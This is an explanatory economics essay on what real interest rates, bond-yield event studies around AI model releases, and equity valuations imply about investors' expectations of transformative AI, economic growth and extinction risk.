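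Both replies concern people who gain a lot or a little. They don't deal with the possibility of losing. If growth is uncertain, the rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

where *V* is the variance of growth, a measure of how far it might stray from its average. Uncertainty lowers the rate for the same reason that fear of a survivable disaster does, and this term can be very large. Take the invented economy in which people value a dollar next year at 98 cents and have risk aversion of 3. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone's consumption rises by 30% next year and a 10% chance that it halves. On average it grows by 22%. Yet the price of a promise of $1 is

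0.98 × (0.9 × 0.455 + 0.1 × 8) = $1.19

which means a real interest rate of about −16%. A worker who thinks that AI will probably make everyone richer, but might take their job, could reasonably pay that much for safety.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built this fear into a full model. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium widens from 6% to more than 20%. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, growth of 11% would give a rate of 12%. Yields in the model fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

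People who live on their wages and can only invest in safe assets drive the safe interest rate down by saving more. Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, writes that they do so "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power."

The model contains a possible answer to the point about wealthy investors. Shareholders in this economy could borrow at almost no interest and earn over 20% a year more on shares. Unlimited borrowing would push the safe rate back up, so the result depends on how strongly the riskiness of shares or a limit on borrowing holds shareholders back. Economists who doubt this result should compare how much workers without shares could save with how much rich investors would like to borrow. If the model is right, investors must also be demanding very high returns on shares, so low interest rates caused by this kind of fear should come with shares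 that are cheap compared with their expected profits.

### The race to own AI, and the savings that follow

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models a world in which AI takes over all human work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives, so households race to accumulate capital beforehand. Because they all do this, they give up consumption without any of them getting ahead.

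Maresca ran the model with Cotra's forecast and with one from the forecasting platform Metaculus, again assuming 30% growth after the AI arrives. Without the race, the one-year real rate was about 3% on either forecast. When households received AI labour in proportion to their wealth, the rate rose to 9.9% on Cotra's forecast and 16.3% on Metaculus's. The 30-year rate rose from 5.7–7.2% to a little over 12%. Making the share of AI labour depend even more steeply on wealth raised rates comparatively little further.

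In this model, a rush to save raises interest rates because a household that lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it. Only capital brings a claim on the future AI labour, so lenders want compensation for losing that claim. The return that capital earns in production falls during the race, as households accumulate more of it, while the rate on bonds stays high.

So the result depends on treating bonds and capital differently. If the winners shared out AI labour according to total wealth, including bonds, a lender would lose nothing by lending, and the extra saving would pull the rate on bonds down along with the return on capital. The race also requires implausibly high saving. Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. According to Blockworks, Maresca now says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities."

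The newsletter Silicon Continent describes the long-run real rate as the price that balances the wealth people want to hold against the assets available to hold, such as government debt, machines and buildings, and company shares. AI can increase both the wealth people want to hold and the supply of assets. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that real rates would rise for a considerable time, because an AI boom would need enormous spending on equipment and make capital more productive. Halperin now gives this effect weight too. In an interview recorded in March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), he mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion and thought that borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing up rates.

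The effect may reverse once companies have built the data centres. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and capital owners value wealth for its own sake, so that they save more as they get richer. AI does work that people used to do, and income shifts from workers to the owners. In the long run the real rate in this model is

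R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where *W* is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they care about having it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth then doubles, it falls to about 1.3%. Economists call this kind of pressure a saving glut.

In Caballero's model, an economy that starts with little AI capital won't reach the rich state if investors price everything correctly. It needs a period in which investors overestimate the return on AI capital, bid up its price and build far more than they otherwise would. Interest rates rise during that period. If enough capital is in place when investors recognise their mistake, the economy settles permanently in the rich state, with more capital, higher wages and a lower interest rate. Otherwise it slides back to where it began.

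This conflicts with the Ramsey rule less than it seems to, because Caballero's economy ends with consumption no longer growing, so *g* is zero and the growth term drops out. While consumption is still growing, that growth raises the rate in his model too. His result shows that AI could make the economy much richer and still leave interest rates low, provided growth doesn't stay high. It also gives a reason to be careful when interpreting a rise in rates, which in his model comes from investors' excessive optimism.

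### Safer government debt

Most observable real interest rates are yields on government bonds, which also depend on the government's ability to pay. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (The Two Cents), the economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue that faster growth makes American debt safer. Tax revenue rises with the economy, but much government spending doesn't. Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. Using official budget rules, they estimate that when slower growth reduces government revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents.

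Lustig and his co-authors estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If investors fully recognised this, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 0.7 points, although a note to the same article gives a fall of about one point. They had already allowed for the usual effect of growth on interest rates, assuming that rates rise one for one with growth. The fall in yields is separate from that effect and comes from lower expected inflation, a smaller reward for holding long bonds, and a higher value placed on Treasuries as safe assets. By their breakdown, lower expected inflation accounts for almost two-fifths of the fall. That part wouldn't lower the yield on an inflation-linked bond, which is the rate that Chow and colleagues use.

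The bond manager PIMCO makes a similar case. It thinks AI may lower the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, because it expects better public finances along with precautionary saving.

These effects could hide a modest acceleration in growth but are much less likely to hide an enormous one. They can lower yields only until investors no longer demand compensation for inflation and budget trouble, while the growth term in the Ramsey rule keeps rising with *g*. Congress might also give away the extra revenue. Lustig and his co-authors note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

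For someone who fears extinction, the same accounts support the opposite conclusion. In their calculation, the government's surpluses over the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion, so the whole $32 trillion market value of the debt depends on what happens after 2055. The government can repay today's bondholders only by finding new lenders who expect the world to last past that date.

### Which forecasts a low rate counts against

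In a 2026 interview, Halperin made a more limited claim than the post had. He said that growth of 30%, or even 10%, would certainly raise interest rates a lot, and that markets showed no strong expectation of it, but he thought 5% growth would be hard to read from rates. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, a move from 2% to 5% growth adds three points to interest rates, while the average estimate from the forecasters' surveys implies about 1.6. Long-term rates had already risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, which Halperin attributed mainly to monetary policy. He considered a boom like that of the late 1990s entirely plausible, and a much greater acceleration possible in twenty years or so.

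The probability and date of transformative AI also limit the evidence from interest rates. A bond keeps its ordinary value if transformative AI has not arrived by the time the bond pays, and the chance of this puts a floor under its price. The table shows the largest rise in the real rate that the Chow model allows, assuming an ordinary rate of 2.8% and that money becomes worthless once the AI arrives.

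| Chance that AI arrives before the bond pays | 2-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 15.9 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 42.6 points | 7.4 points | 2.4 points |

A ten-year rate near its usual level is strong evidence that investors don't think there is a 50% chance of abundance or extinction within ten years. It is almost no evidence that they dismiss a 10% chance, because that would raise the rate by only about a point, and ordinary economic news can move it as much. An expectation of transformative AI in the 2050s would also be hard to detect in 30-year bond rates, since a 50% chance adds at most 2.4 points and an ageing population could offset much of that.

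If investors expected transformative AI very soon, the effect should be clearest in short-term bonds. But central banks have a large influence on real rates over a year or two, so Chow and colleagues rely on longer-term bonds. If a central bank held rates down while everyone rushed to spend, the expectation would show up as surging demand and inflation instead.

A forecast about AI also has to be about consumption or survival to imply higher interest rates. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't imply that people will be 30% richer in 2028. If factories, regulation or the need for physical experiments delay the effects by ten years, a low ten-year interest rate is consistent with the forecast.

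Finally, a small fear of becoming poor can offset the effect of expected transformative AI on interest rates, just as it could offset a yearly risk of extinction. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance that the next ten years are ordinary, a 45% chance that AI brings abundance or extinction, and a 5% chance that it leaves them with a tenth of what they would otherwise have had, though their government still pays its debts. With σ at 1, a dollar in that last future is worth ten times its ordinary value, so the 5% chance counts as much as a 50% chance of an ordinary future. This investor would pay about $0.76 for a promise of $1 in ten years, the same as an investor who expected no transformative AI.

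## What bond yields have done as AI advanced

Long-term real rates have about doubled since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The American 30-year real rate averaged 1.60% in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2.73% in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On 20 August the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%, highest in nearly 25 years* (2026). By 23 November the yield had reached 3.19%, according to Trading Economics data quoted in *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German investment site Aktiencheck.

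| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
| October 2022 | 1.71% |
| November 2022 | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| December 2025 | 2.58% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |
| 20 August 2026 (auction) | 2.97% |
| 23 November 2026 (Trading Economics) | 3.19% |

This could be the rise that Chow and colleagues said was missing. If beliefs about AI caused the whole 1.6-point rise since November 2022, investors would have had to go from seeing no chance of transformative AI within thirty years to seeing at least a 37% chance, even if money became worthless as soon as it arrived.

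But the yield rose even more before ChatGPT came out, gaining over two percentage points between November 2021 and October 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation.

### Other reasons for the rise

The Federal Reserve was raising rates again in 2026. Another Aktiencheck article, *US-Anleihen* (2026), put American inflation at 3.7% and the Fed's policy rate at 4.00%. Traders expected rate increases in December and January and at least one more by the end of 2027. Inflation shouldn't directly raise the yield on an inflation-protected bond, but investors who expect high short-term rates for years won't accept a much lower yield on a long bond.

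Politics and war also moved yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows big jumps in real yields after the American tariff announcements of April 2025 and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Econbrowser's *The Change in 10 Year Yields* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose by 0.22 percentage points between 27 February and 30 April 2026, and attributes 0.15 points of the rise to higher expected real rates. That estimate doesn't show whether investors expected stricter central banking or faster growth, since both would raise expected rates.

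Government borrowing affects yields because investors have to hold the bonds. The day before the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Treasury would double its buybacks of long-term bonds and rely more on short-term debt. Enna reported that the 30-year yield fell by about 0.09 percentage points before recovering a little.

AI companies are borrowing too. Wachter and Wachter put the capital spending of five large technology companies at $155 billion in 2022, $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026, or about 14% of private fixed investment in the United States. Halperin thinks borrowing for these projects is pushing up rates. That could happen simply because companies expect the projects to be profitable, even if nobody expects 30% growth or extinction.

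The inflation-linked yield may also overstate the real rate. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields roughly measures expected inflation. At a ten-year auction on 19 November, it was only 2.15 points, the lowest at such an auction since January 2021, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). Enna considered this unrealistically low, since inflation had averaged about 3.4% over the previous decade. If investors really expected 2.65% inflation, about half a point of the 2.903% yield at that auction came from weak demand for inflation-linked bonds.

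These causes overlapped and mostly pushed yields in the same direction, so we can't determine from the level of the yield how much each contributed. Fear of job losses or greater demand for safe assets may also have held yields down at the same time.

The level of real yields can still rule out some beliefs. The five-year real yield was 2.58% on 23 November. If investors had seen a 50% chance of extinction or abundance within five years, it would have been about 15%, even if the rate without AI had been close to zero. Belief in a 10% chance is harder to rule out, because it would add only about 2.1 percentage points.

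### Thirty release dates

Economists can use event studies to separate AI from the other causes. Andrews and Farboodi ran one on the release dates of major new models. The first version, published in 2025, used 15 dates from 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell. Andrews, who had thought growth expectations might rise, called the decline "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

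The July 2026 version covers model releases on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The releases come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about twelve weeks in total. They also ran the analysis with 15 days on each side.

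The windows overlap, so they could not just average the changes. They used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. For a day five days after one release and three days before another, both releases contribute to the estimated change. The method assumes that every release has the same effect, apart from chance. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change over the window.

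Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

If a long-term yield typically moves by 0.06 percentage points a day, chance alone would typically move it by about a third of a point over 31 trading days. Averaging over 30 separate windows would reduce this to about 0.06 points, or about 0.09 for the longer windows. An average decline of 0.1 points is therefore not far outside what chance could produce, particularly in the longer windows.

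Andrews and Farboodi tested this more carefully in two ways. For the permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and measured the change in yields around those days. They repeated this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produced changes as extreme as the real ones. This test assumes that labs choose their release dates at random within each year. For the time-shift test, they kept the real dates and shifted the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for clustered releases, but it needs a long stretch of later data, so they could use only 22 of the 30 dates.

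Each p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. With many maturities tested, some would look significant by luck, so the table shows p-values corrected for this.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
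| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Taken together, the 30 releases give significant results at the usual 5% level only in the shorter window and only on the permutation test.

### Good and bad news about AI progress

The table splits releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, whose users predict when someone will announce the first "general" AI system. The question requires a single system that can pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where it moved earlier. In the shorter window, releases that brought the forecast forward by more also tended to come with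 larger declines in yields. The rank correlation for ten-year inflation-linked bonds was 0.61 in that window, but 0.22 and no longer significant in the longer one.

This is better evidence than the pooled result that AI caused the declines, because a coincidence would have to match the forecasts as well as the dates. However, the forecasts also react to other news, and some releases came so close together that their forecast changes are almost the same. OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models between 12 and 18 November 2025, and the 31-day windows around the first and last releases share 27 days.

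If good news about AI lowers yields, then bad news should raise them, but yields hardly moved around the 13 other releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 around the 17. But forecasters put that probability above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of the difference comes from a few early releases.

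### What else moved

Around the AI releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or longer rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones. Fear of extinction alone shouldn't change this relative price, so investors may have come to expect less inflation in the long run.

The Two Cents article argues that yields fell because government debt became safer. If so, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. Corporate bond yields also fell around the 17 releases, which suggests that the cause wasn't specific to the government. That evidence is weaker, since AI news could have made companies safer too.

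The S&P 500 and Nvidia, whose chips most of the major labs use, showed no clear pattern either. It is odd that AI news would move thirty-year government bonds but not the shares of the main seller of AI chips. Noise may have hidden a reaction. If Nvidia's price moves by 3% on a typical day, chance alone would move the average over thirty of the longer windows by about 4%, so the test could easily miss a real reaction of that size. Shareholders may also have anticipated the releases.

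### How large the implied changes in belief are

To work out what investors might have been thinking, Andrews and Farboodi turned to a model close to the one behind the Ramsey rule. It looks at forward rates, which are the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting in the future, in this case ten years from now. In the model,

change in the forward rate = σ × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome

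where the extreme outcome is either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Greater uncertainty about growth would lower the more distant forward rates by more, but the decline was about equal at every horizon. They therefore set uncertainty aside. The average release lowered forward rates by 0.098 points. With σ at 2, this means either that expected growth fell by 0.049 points a year or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two.

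Over the 30 releases, these small changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth, for example from 2% a year to about half a percent, or a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. In the second case, investors in November 2022 would have had to expect at least a 2.93% chance in every year after the first ten, or about 26% over a decade, and then lower it almost to zero as AI improved. News between the releases could have pushed their beliefs back up, but the effect would have had to be very large. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

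The size of the decline is also hard to reconcile with the overall change in yields. If thirty releases had each lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, they would have lowered them by three points in total. But the 30-year real yield rose by about one point over the period, so other factors would have had to raise it by about four points.

### Open and closed models

One response to this problem is that the sample contains the wrong releases. In Andrews and Farboodi's main sample, the flagship models are all closed, meaning only the company that built them can run or modify them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. Its sample covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open ones include Meta's Llama models and releases from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

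The two kinds of release had opposite effects. In the 15 trading days before and after a closed release, the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend. Around an open release, it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. The increase was less certain than the decline, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, but the difference between the two kinds of release was clear. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same directions, but only about half to two-thirds as much. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

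This removes the implausible total, since the increases around open releases roughly cancel the declines around closed ones. It also makes the declines harder to attribute to changing beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both. Splitting the releases by model quality, distance from the best available model or country of origin didn't explain the difference.

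Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI. If closed models concentrate the gains in a few companies and open models spread them, they could affect growth and saving differently. Open models might also lead many ordinary companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would raise yields. Or the release dates might coincide with other market movements.

Björkegren's results also conflict with the split between good and bad news. In the larger sample, the Metaculus forecasts didn't consistently distinguish releases around which yields rose from those around which they fell. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, they still found that yields fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, though the result was less statistically significant.

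### Weaknesses of the design

Both studies depend on the assumption that nothing else systematically moved yields around release dates. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi added measures of economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news to the regression. They also drew their random dates from central bank meetings, technology conferences, economic announcements and bond auctions. The declines in long-maturity yields around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward remained statistically significant. Dropping any one release changed little, but the result was no longer significant when they dropped certain combinations of two or three.

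These checks handle a few unusual dates better than a general habit of releasing models in favourable conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. That timing was presumably a coincidence, but checks on individual dates would not reveal a tendency among labs to launch when financial markets are calm or to avoid weeks crowded with other news.

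It is also hard to explain why yields began to fall two or three weeks before the average model release. Some outsiders see models before the public does. METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. But it isn't obvious how a few testers could move one of the largest bond markets in the world as early as two or three weeks ahead. Rumours and public hints from the labs might explain the early fall, as might news unrelated to AI.

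The 30 events are much less informative than they appear because their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the sample has only about 800, so the average day falls in more than two windows. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025. The regression can separate the effects of the releases only by assuming that they were all the same, but the split by forecasts assumes that they differed.

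The direction of the effect is not by itself a reason to doubt it. The Ramsey rule predicts that faster AI progress will raise yields, but greater demand for safe savings could lower them. Still, if researchers can explain a decline as easily as a rise, the theory did not predict the result, and we should want stronger statistical evidence than for a result it did predict.

The pattern is moderate evidence that bond investors react to AI news. It is hard to reconcile with the view that they ignore AI completely, but a study of the 2026 releases could easily weaken or reverse the pattern.

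### Why the declines reveal little about extinction

If the releases had only made investors more afraid of extinction, yields would have risen around them. Yields fell, so greater fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation. That fear may still have grown, because a smaller increase in the fear of a survivable disaster can outweigh its effect on yields. For example, if a release raised the yearly risk of extinction by 0.1 points and the yearly risk that everyone's consumption halves by only 0.03 points, yields would fall by about 0.1 points, much as they did in the study.

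An event study also measures changes in belief, not the beliefs themselves. Yields would fall by about 0.1 percentage points whether investors lowered the yearly chance of extinction or abundance from 3.0% to 2.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. In the first case, investors would still see a nearly 60% chance of one of these outcomes within thirty years, compared with about 3% in the second.

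## Whether share prices already assume transformative AI

A share's payments can grow with the economy, while a safe bond pays the same amount however the economy does. Investors who expect AI to enrich companies should therefore pay a lot for shares today. Share prices are high: in May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times its companies' yearly dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter, who tried to estimate how much AI progress that price implies.

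### Reading growth from a dividend yield

Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors expect the dividend to grow by 3% a year for ever. If they require a return of 8%, the share is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.03) = $20. A buyer at that price gets 5% a year in dividends and 3% from growth. In general,

dividend yield = required return − growth

Anyone who knows the yield and the return that investors require can therefore calculate the growth they expect.

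A price of 94 times dividends means a dividend yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter estimated the required return by adding an assumed equity premium of 5% to the 2.7% yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds and rounding the total to 8%. Subtracting the dividend yield from the required return implies that dividends must grow by about 7% a year after inflation, indefinitely. The American economy usually grows by 2 or 3% a year, so 7% looks like a forecast of economic transformation.

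However, the formula is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs when the yield is this low. If investors expected one percentage point less growth, the yield would have to rise to 2.06% and share prices would fall by almost half. Nearly three-quarters of the price comes from dividends more than thirty years away, which nobody can forecast with any confidence.

The calculation also can't show whether investors fear extinction, because for a given bond yield it gives the same answer whether they see a 1% yearly risk or none. Any risk they see has already raised the 2.7% bond yield, so the 7% describes growth only in futures where people survive.

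### How often another AI boom would have to come

To turn 7% growth into a forecast about AI, Wachter and Wachter estimated the size of an AI boom from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which comes to $2.45 trillion over 2024–2027. The companies had spent only about a quarter of that by the end of 2025. The rest is forecast, and the $1.09 trillion for 2027 is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the five had published a figure.

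The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned about 155/0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. In the model, companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, which keeps their capital in proportion to their productivity. So if productivity is multiplied by J, they replace a year's wear on the old equipment, buy enough to reach the new level, and then replace the wear on the larger stock for three years:

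620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75 × J) = 2,452

This gives a J of about 2.7. A smaller jump in productivity would mean that the companies are wasting money.

The expected frequency of these jumps can then be inferred from the share price. Each jump raises productivity by 170%, so a 4% chance of one each year produces average growth of about 7%. On this reading, investors expect another AI boom about once every 25 years.

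Wachter and Wachter also published scenarios for 2030 in which further jumps may come in 2029 and 2030. They chose a 50% chance for each because that is the most uncertain assumption possible, and didn't derive it from share prices.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed probability | GDP added by AI | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

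The lowest scenario is far above economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. But even the highest adds only about 7% a year to growth over seven years. By comparison, an economy growing at 30% a year would be about six times as large after seven years.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The 4% figure depends on the equity premium that investors require, which nobody can observe. Each percentage point added to the premium raises the figure by about 0.6 points. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The buyback and ordinary-growth figures are illustrative.

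| Assumption | Growth that AI must supply | Yearly chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Equity premium of 5% (the original) | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Equity premium of 8% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Equity premium of 3% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Premium of 5%, buybacks of 1.5% a year | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Premium of 5%, ordinary growth of 2% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Premium of 3%, with both | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The original calculation leaves out buybacks, in which companies return money to shareholders by buying their own shares. If companies retire 1.5% of their shares each year, dividends per share grow by about 1.5% a year even if total dividends stay flat, and this growth doesn't require AI. The calculation should use buybacks minus the new shares that companies issue to staff and investors, which is less than the headline buyback totals.

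Wachter and Wachter also attribute all the growth to AI, although dividends were already growing before ChatGPT. If ordinary growth would have continued at 2%, AI has to explain only the growth above that. With a 3% premium and both adjustments, the same share prices fit a yearly chance of less than 1%.

Other corrections raise the estimated chance of a jump. The 7% growth is for the whole S&P 500, but a jump in the model raises productivity only in the AI sector. If AI companies paid only half of all dividends, jumps would at first have to come about twice as often. Jumps must also come more often if equipment lasts longer. If it loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25%, the estimated jump shrinks from a factor of 2.7 to 2.2, and producing the same growth takes about a 5.7% chance of a jump each year.

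### Whether managers are building too much

The 2.7 figure measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Managers may also be in a race. If each of five companies expects to win most of the market, together they will build enough for several times as many customers as exist.

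To check how much the race might matter, Wachter and Wachter assumed that each company expected to be the only survivor. Even then, the productivity increase needed to justify a company's spending ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so a race alone doesn't explain the spending.

Companies could also invest less than a technology justifies, because their managers are cautious or because they restrict supply to keep prices high. Overbuilding doesn't prove that a technology's benefits were illusory. Output per person nearly tripled during the American railway construction boom, and the railways abandoned 63% of their peak mileage only decades later. If the AI boom fails to arrive, though, Wachter and Wachter expect the spending to be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

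### Why a high price for an AI company is hard to interpret

In an appendix to their 2023 post on interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called the attempt to read AI timelines from the shares of AI companies "simply futile", though those shares might seem a more direct measure of expectations than the dividend yield of the whole market.

Their main reason was that AI companies can earn high profits only if the AI is aligned. If it kills everyone, their shares and all other assets will be worth nothing. A high share price can therefore reflect hopes for AI but not the size of the danger.

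Even if AI goes well, the gains may go to someone other than shareholders, so an investor could be sure that AI will transform the economy and still refuse to pay much for a company that sells it. OpenAI had promised at the time to cap its investors' profits, and Chow and colleagues thought a government would probably try to nationalise a company that built truly transformative AI. Competition could also pass the gains to customers as lower prices or to suppliers as higher costs. Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% to 58% of its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, an article on the German investment site Aktiencheck.

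Another objection has weakened since 2023. Chow and colleagues pointed out that no share index would include the leading labs, because they were private. Anthropic now trades publicly, as does SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it won't go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

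The last objection concerns interest rates. Expected growth raises future profits, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises the return that investors require, by σ times the extra growth. Start from a yield of 1.06% and add one point of expected growth:

| σ (preference for steady consumption) | Change in required return | New dividend yield | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 points | 0.56% | almost double |
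| 1 | +1 point | 1.06% | unchanged |
| 2 | +2 points | 2.06% | almost halve |

Economists disagree about σ, and therefore about whether good news about growth should raise or lower the ratio of share prices to dividends. Chow and colleagues cite John Cochrane's view that it lowers the ratio.

Wachter and Wachter use two of these answers in the same paper. When they infer the 4% chance, they hold the required return fixed, arguing that global investors will supply capital at a constant price. When they later calculate interest rates, they let it adjust, with σ set to 1. There, a claim on everything people consume is worth 49.5 times a year's consumption whether AI booms come every 25 years or never, so nobody could infer anything about AI from its price. The 4% estimate therefore depends on global capital being plentiful enough that an AI boom doesn't raise the return investors demand. Halperin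 thinks data-centre borrowing is already pushing up rates, which counts against this assumption.

### Comparing AI shares with other shares

Readers of the appendix replied that comparing shares with each other avoids the problem with interest rates. Chow and colleagues had linked to one commenter's interpretation of chip companies' prices. That commenter argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that investors who expected imminent transformative growth would bid up semiconductor companies relative to the rest of the market. These companies are mostly listed, new private competitors can't easily displace them, and they benefit whenever demand for computing rises.

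This is a good answer to the objections about interest rates and private labs, but it doesn't show how high the price should be. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Chow and colleagues also posted the appendix, noted that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no transformative AI.

Another exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum showed how easily such estimates go wrong. Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI for a rumoured maximum return of $105 billion. A commenter multiplied this return by ten, the ratio of Microsoft's market value to its yearly revenue, and concluded that the deal should add $1 trillion, or 60%, to the company's value. A reply pointed out that the ratio applies to revenue that comes in every year. If the money arrived over ten years, the same method would give an increase of about 6%. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it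 announced the deal, within their normal daily range.

Share prices might still be more reliable than interest rates because of what fund managers are paid to do. Another LessWrong commenter argued that clients pay managers to choose shares that rise, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and advise clients to spend their savings. Competition would then keep AI companies fairly priced against other companies while interest rates stayed wrong. If so, the market is most informative about how profitable AI will be and least informative about extinction, since sudden extinction would show mainly in interest rates.

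### AI shares as insurance against AI

Investors may also pay high prices for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy the shares to insure their incomes against it. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface and an outline, and AI agents produced almost all the rest.

In the model, an AI "singularity" has a small chance of happening each year. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, because most of the gains go to founders and other holders of private stakes that ordinary investors can't buy. The investor's consumption therefore falls by a quarter. Dividends from listed AI companies grow 3.2-fold, while those from other companies grow only 1.2-fold, so the AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

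Chen sets risk aversion at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴ = 3.16 times as much to the poorer investor. With a 1% chance of a singularity, a claim on next year's dividend, before ordinary discounting, is worth

- AI companies: 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 3.2 = 1.09
- other companies: 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.03

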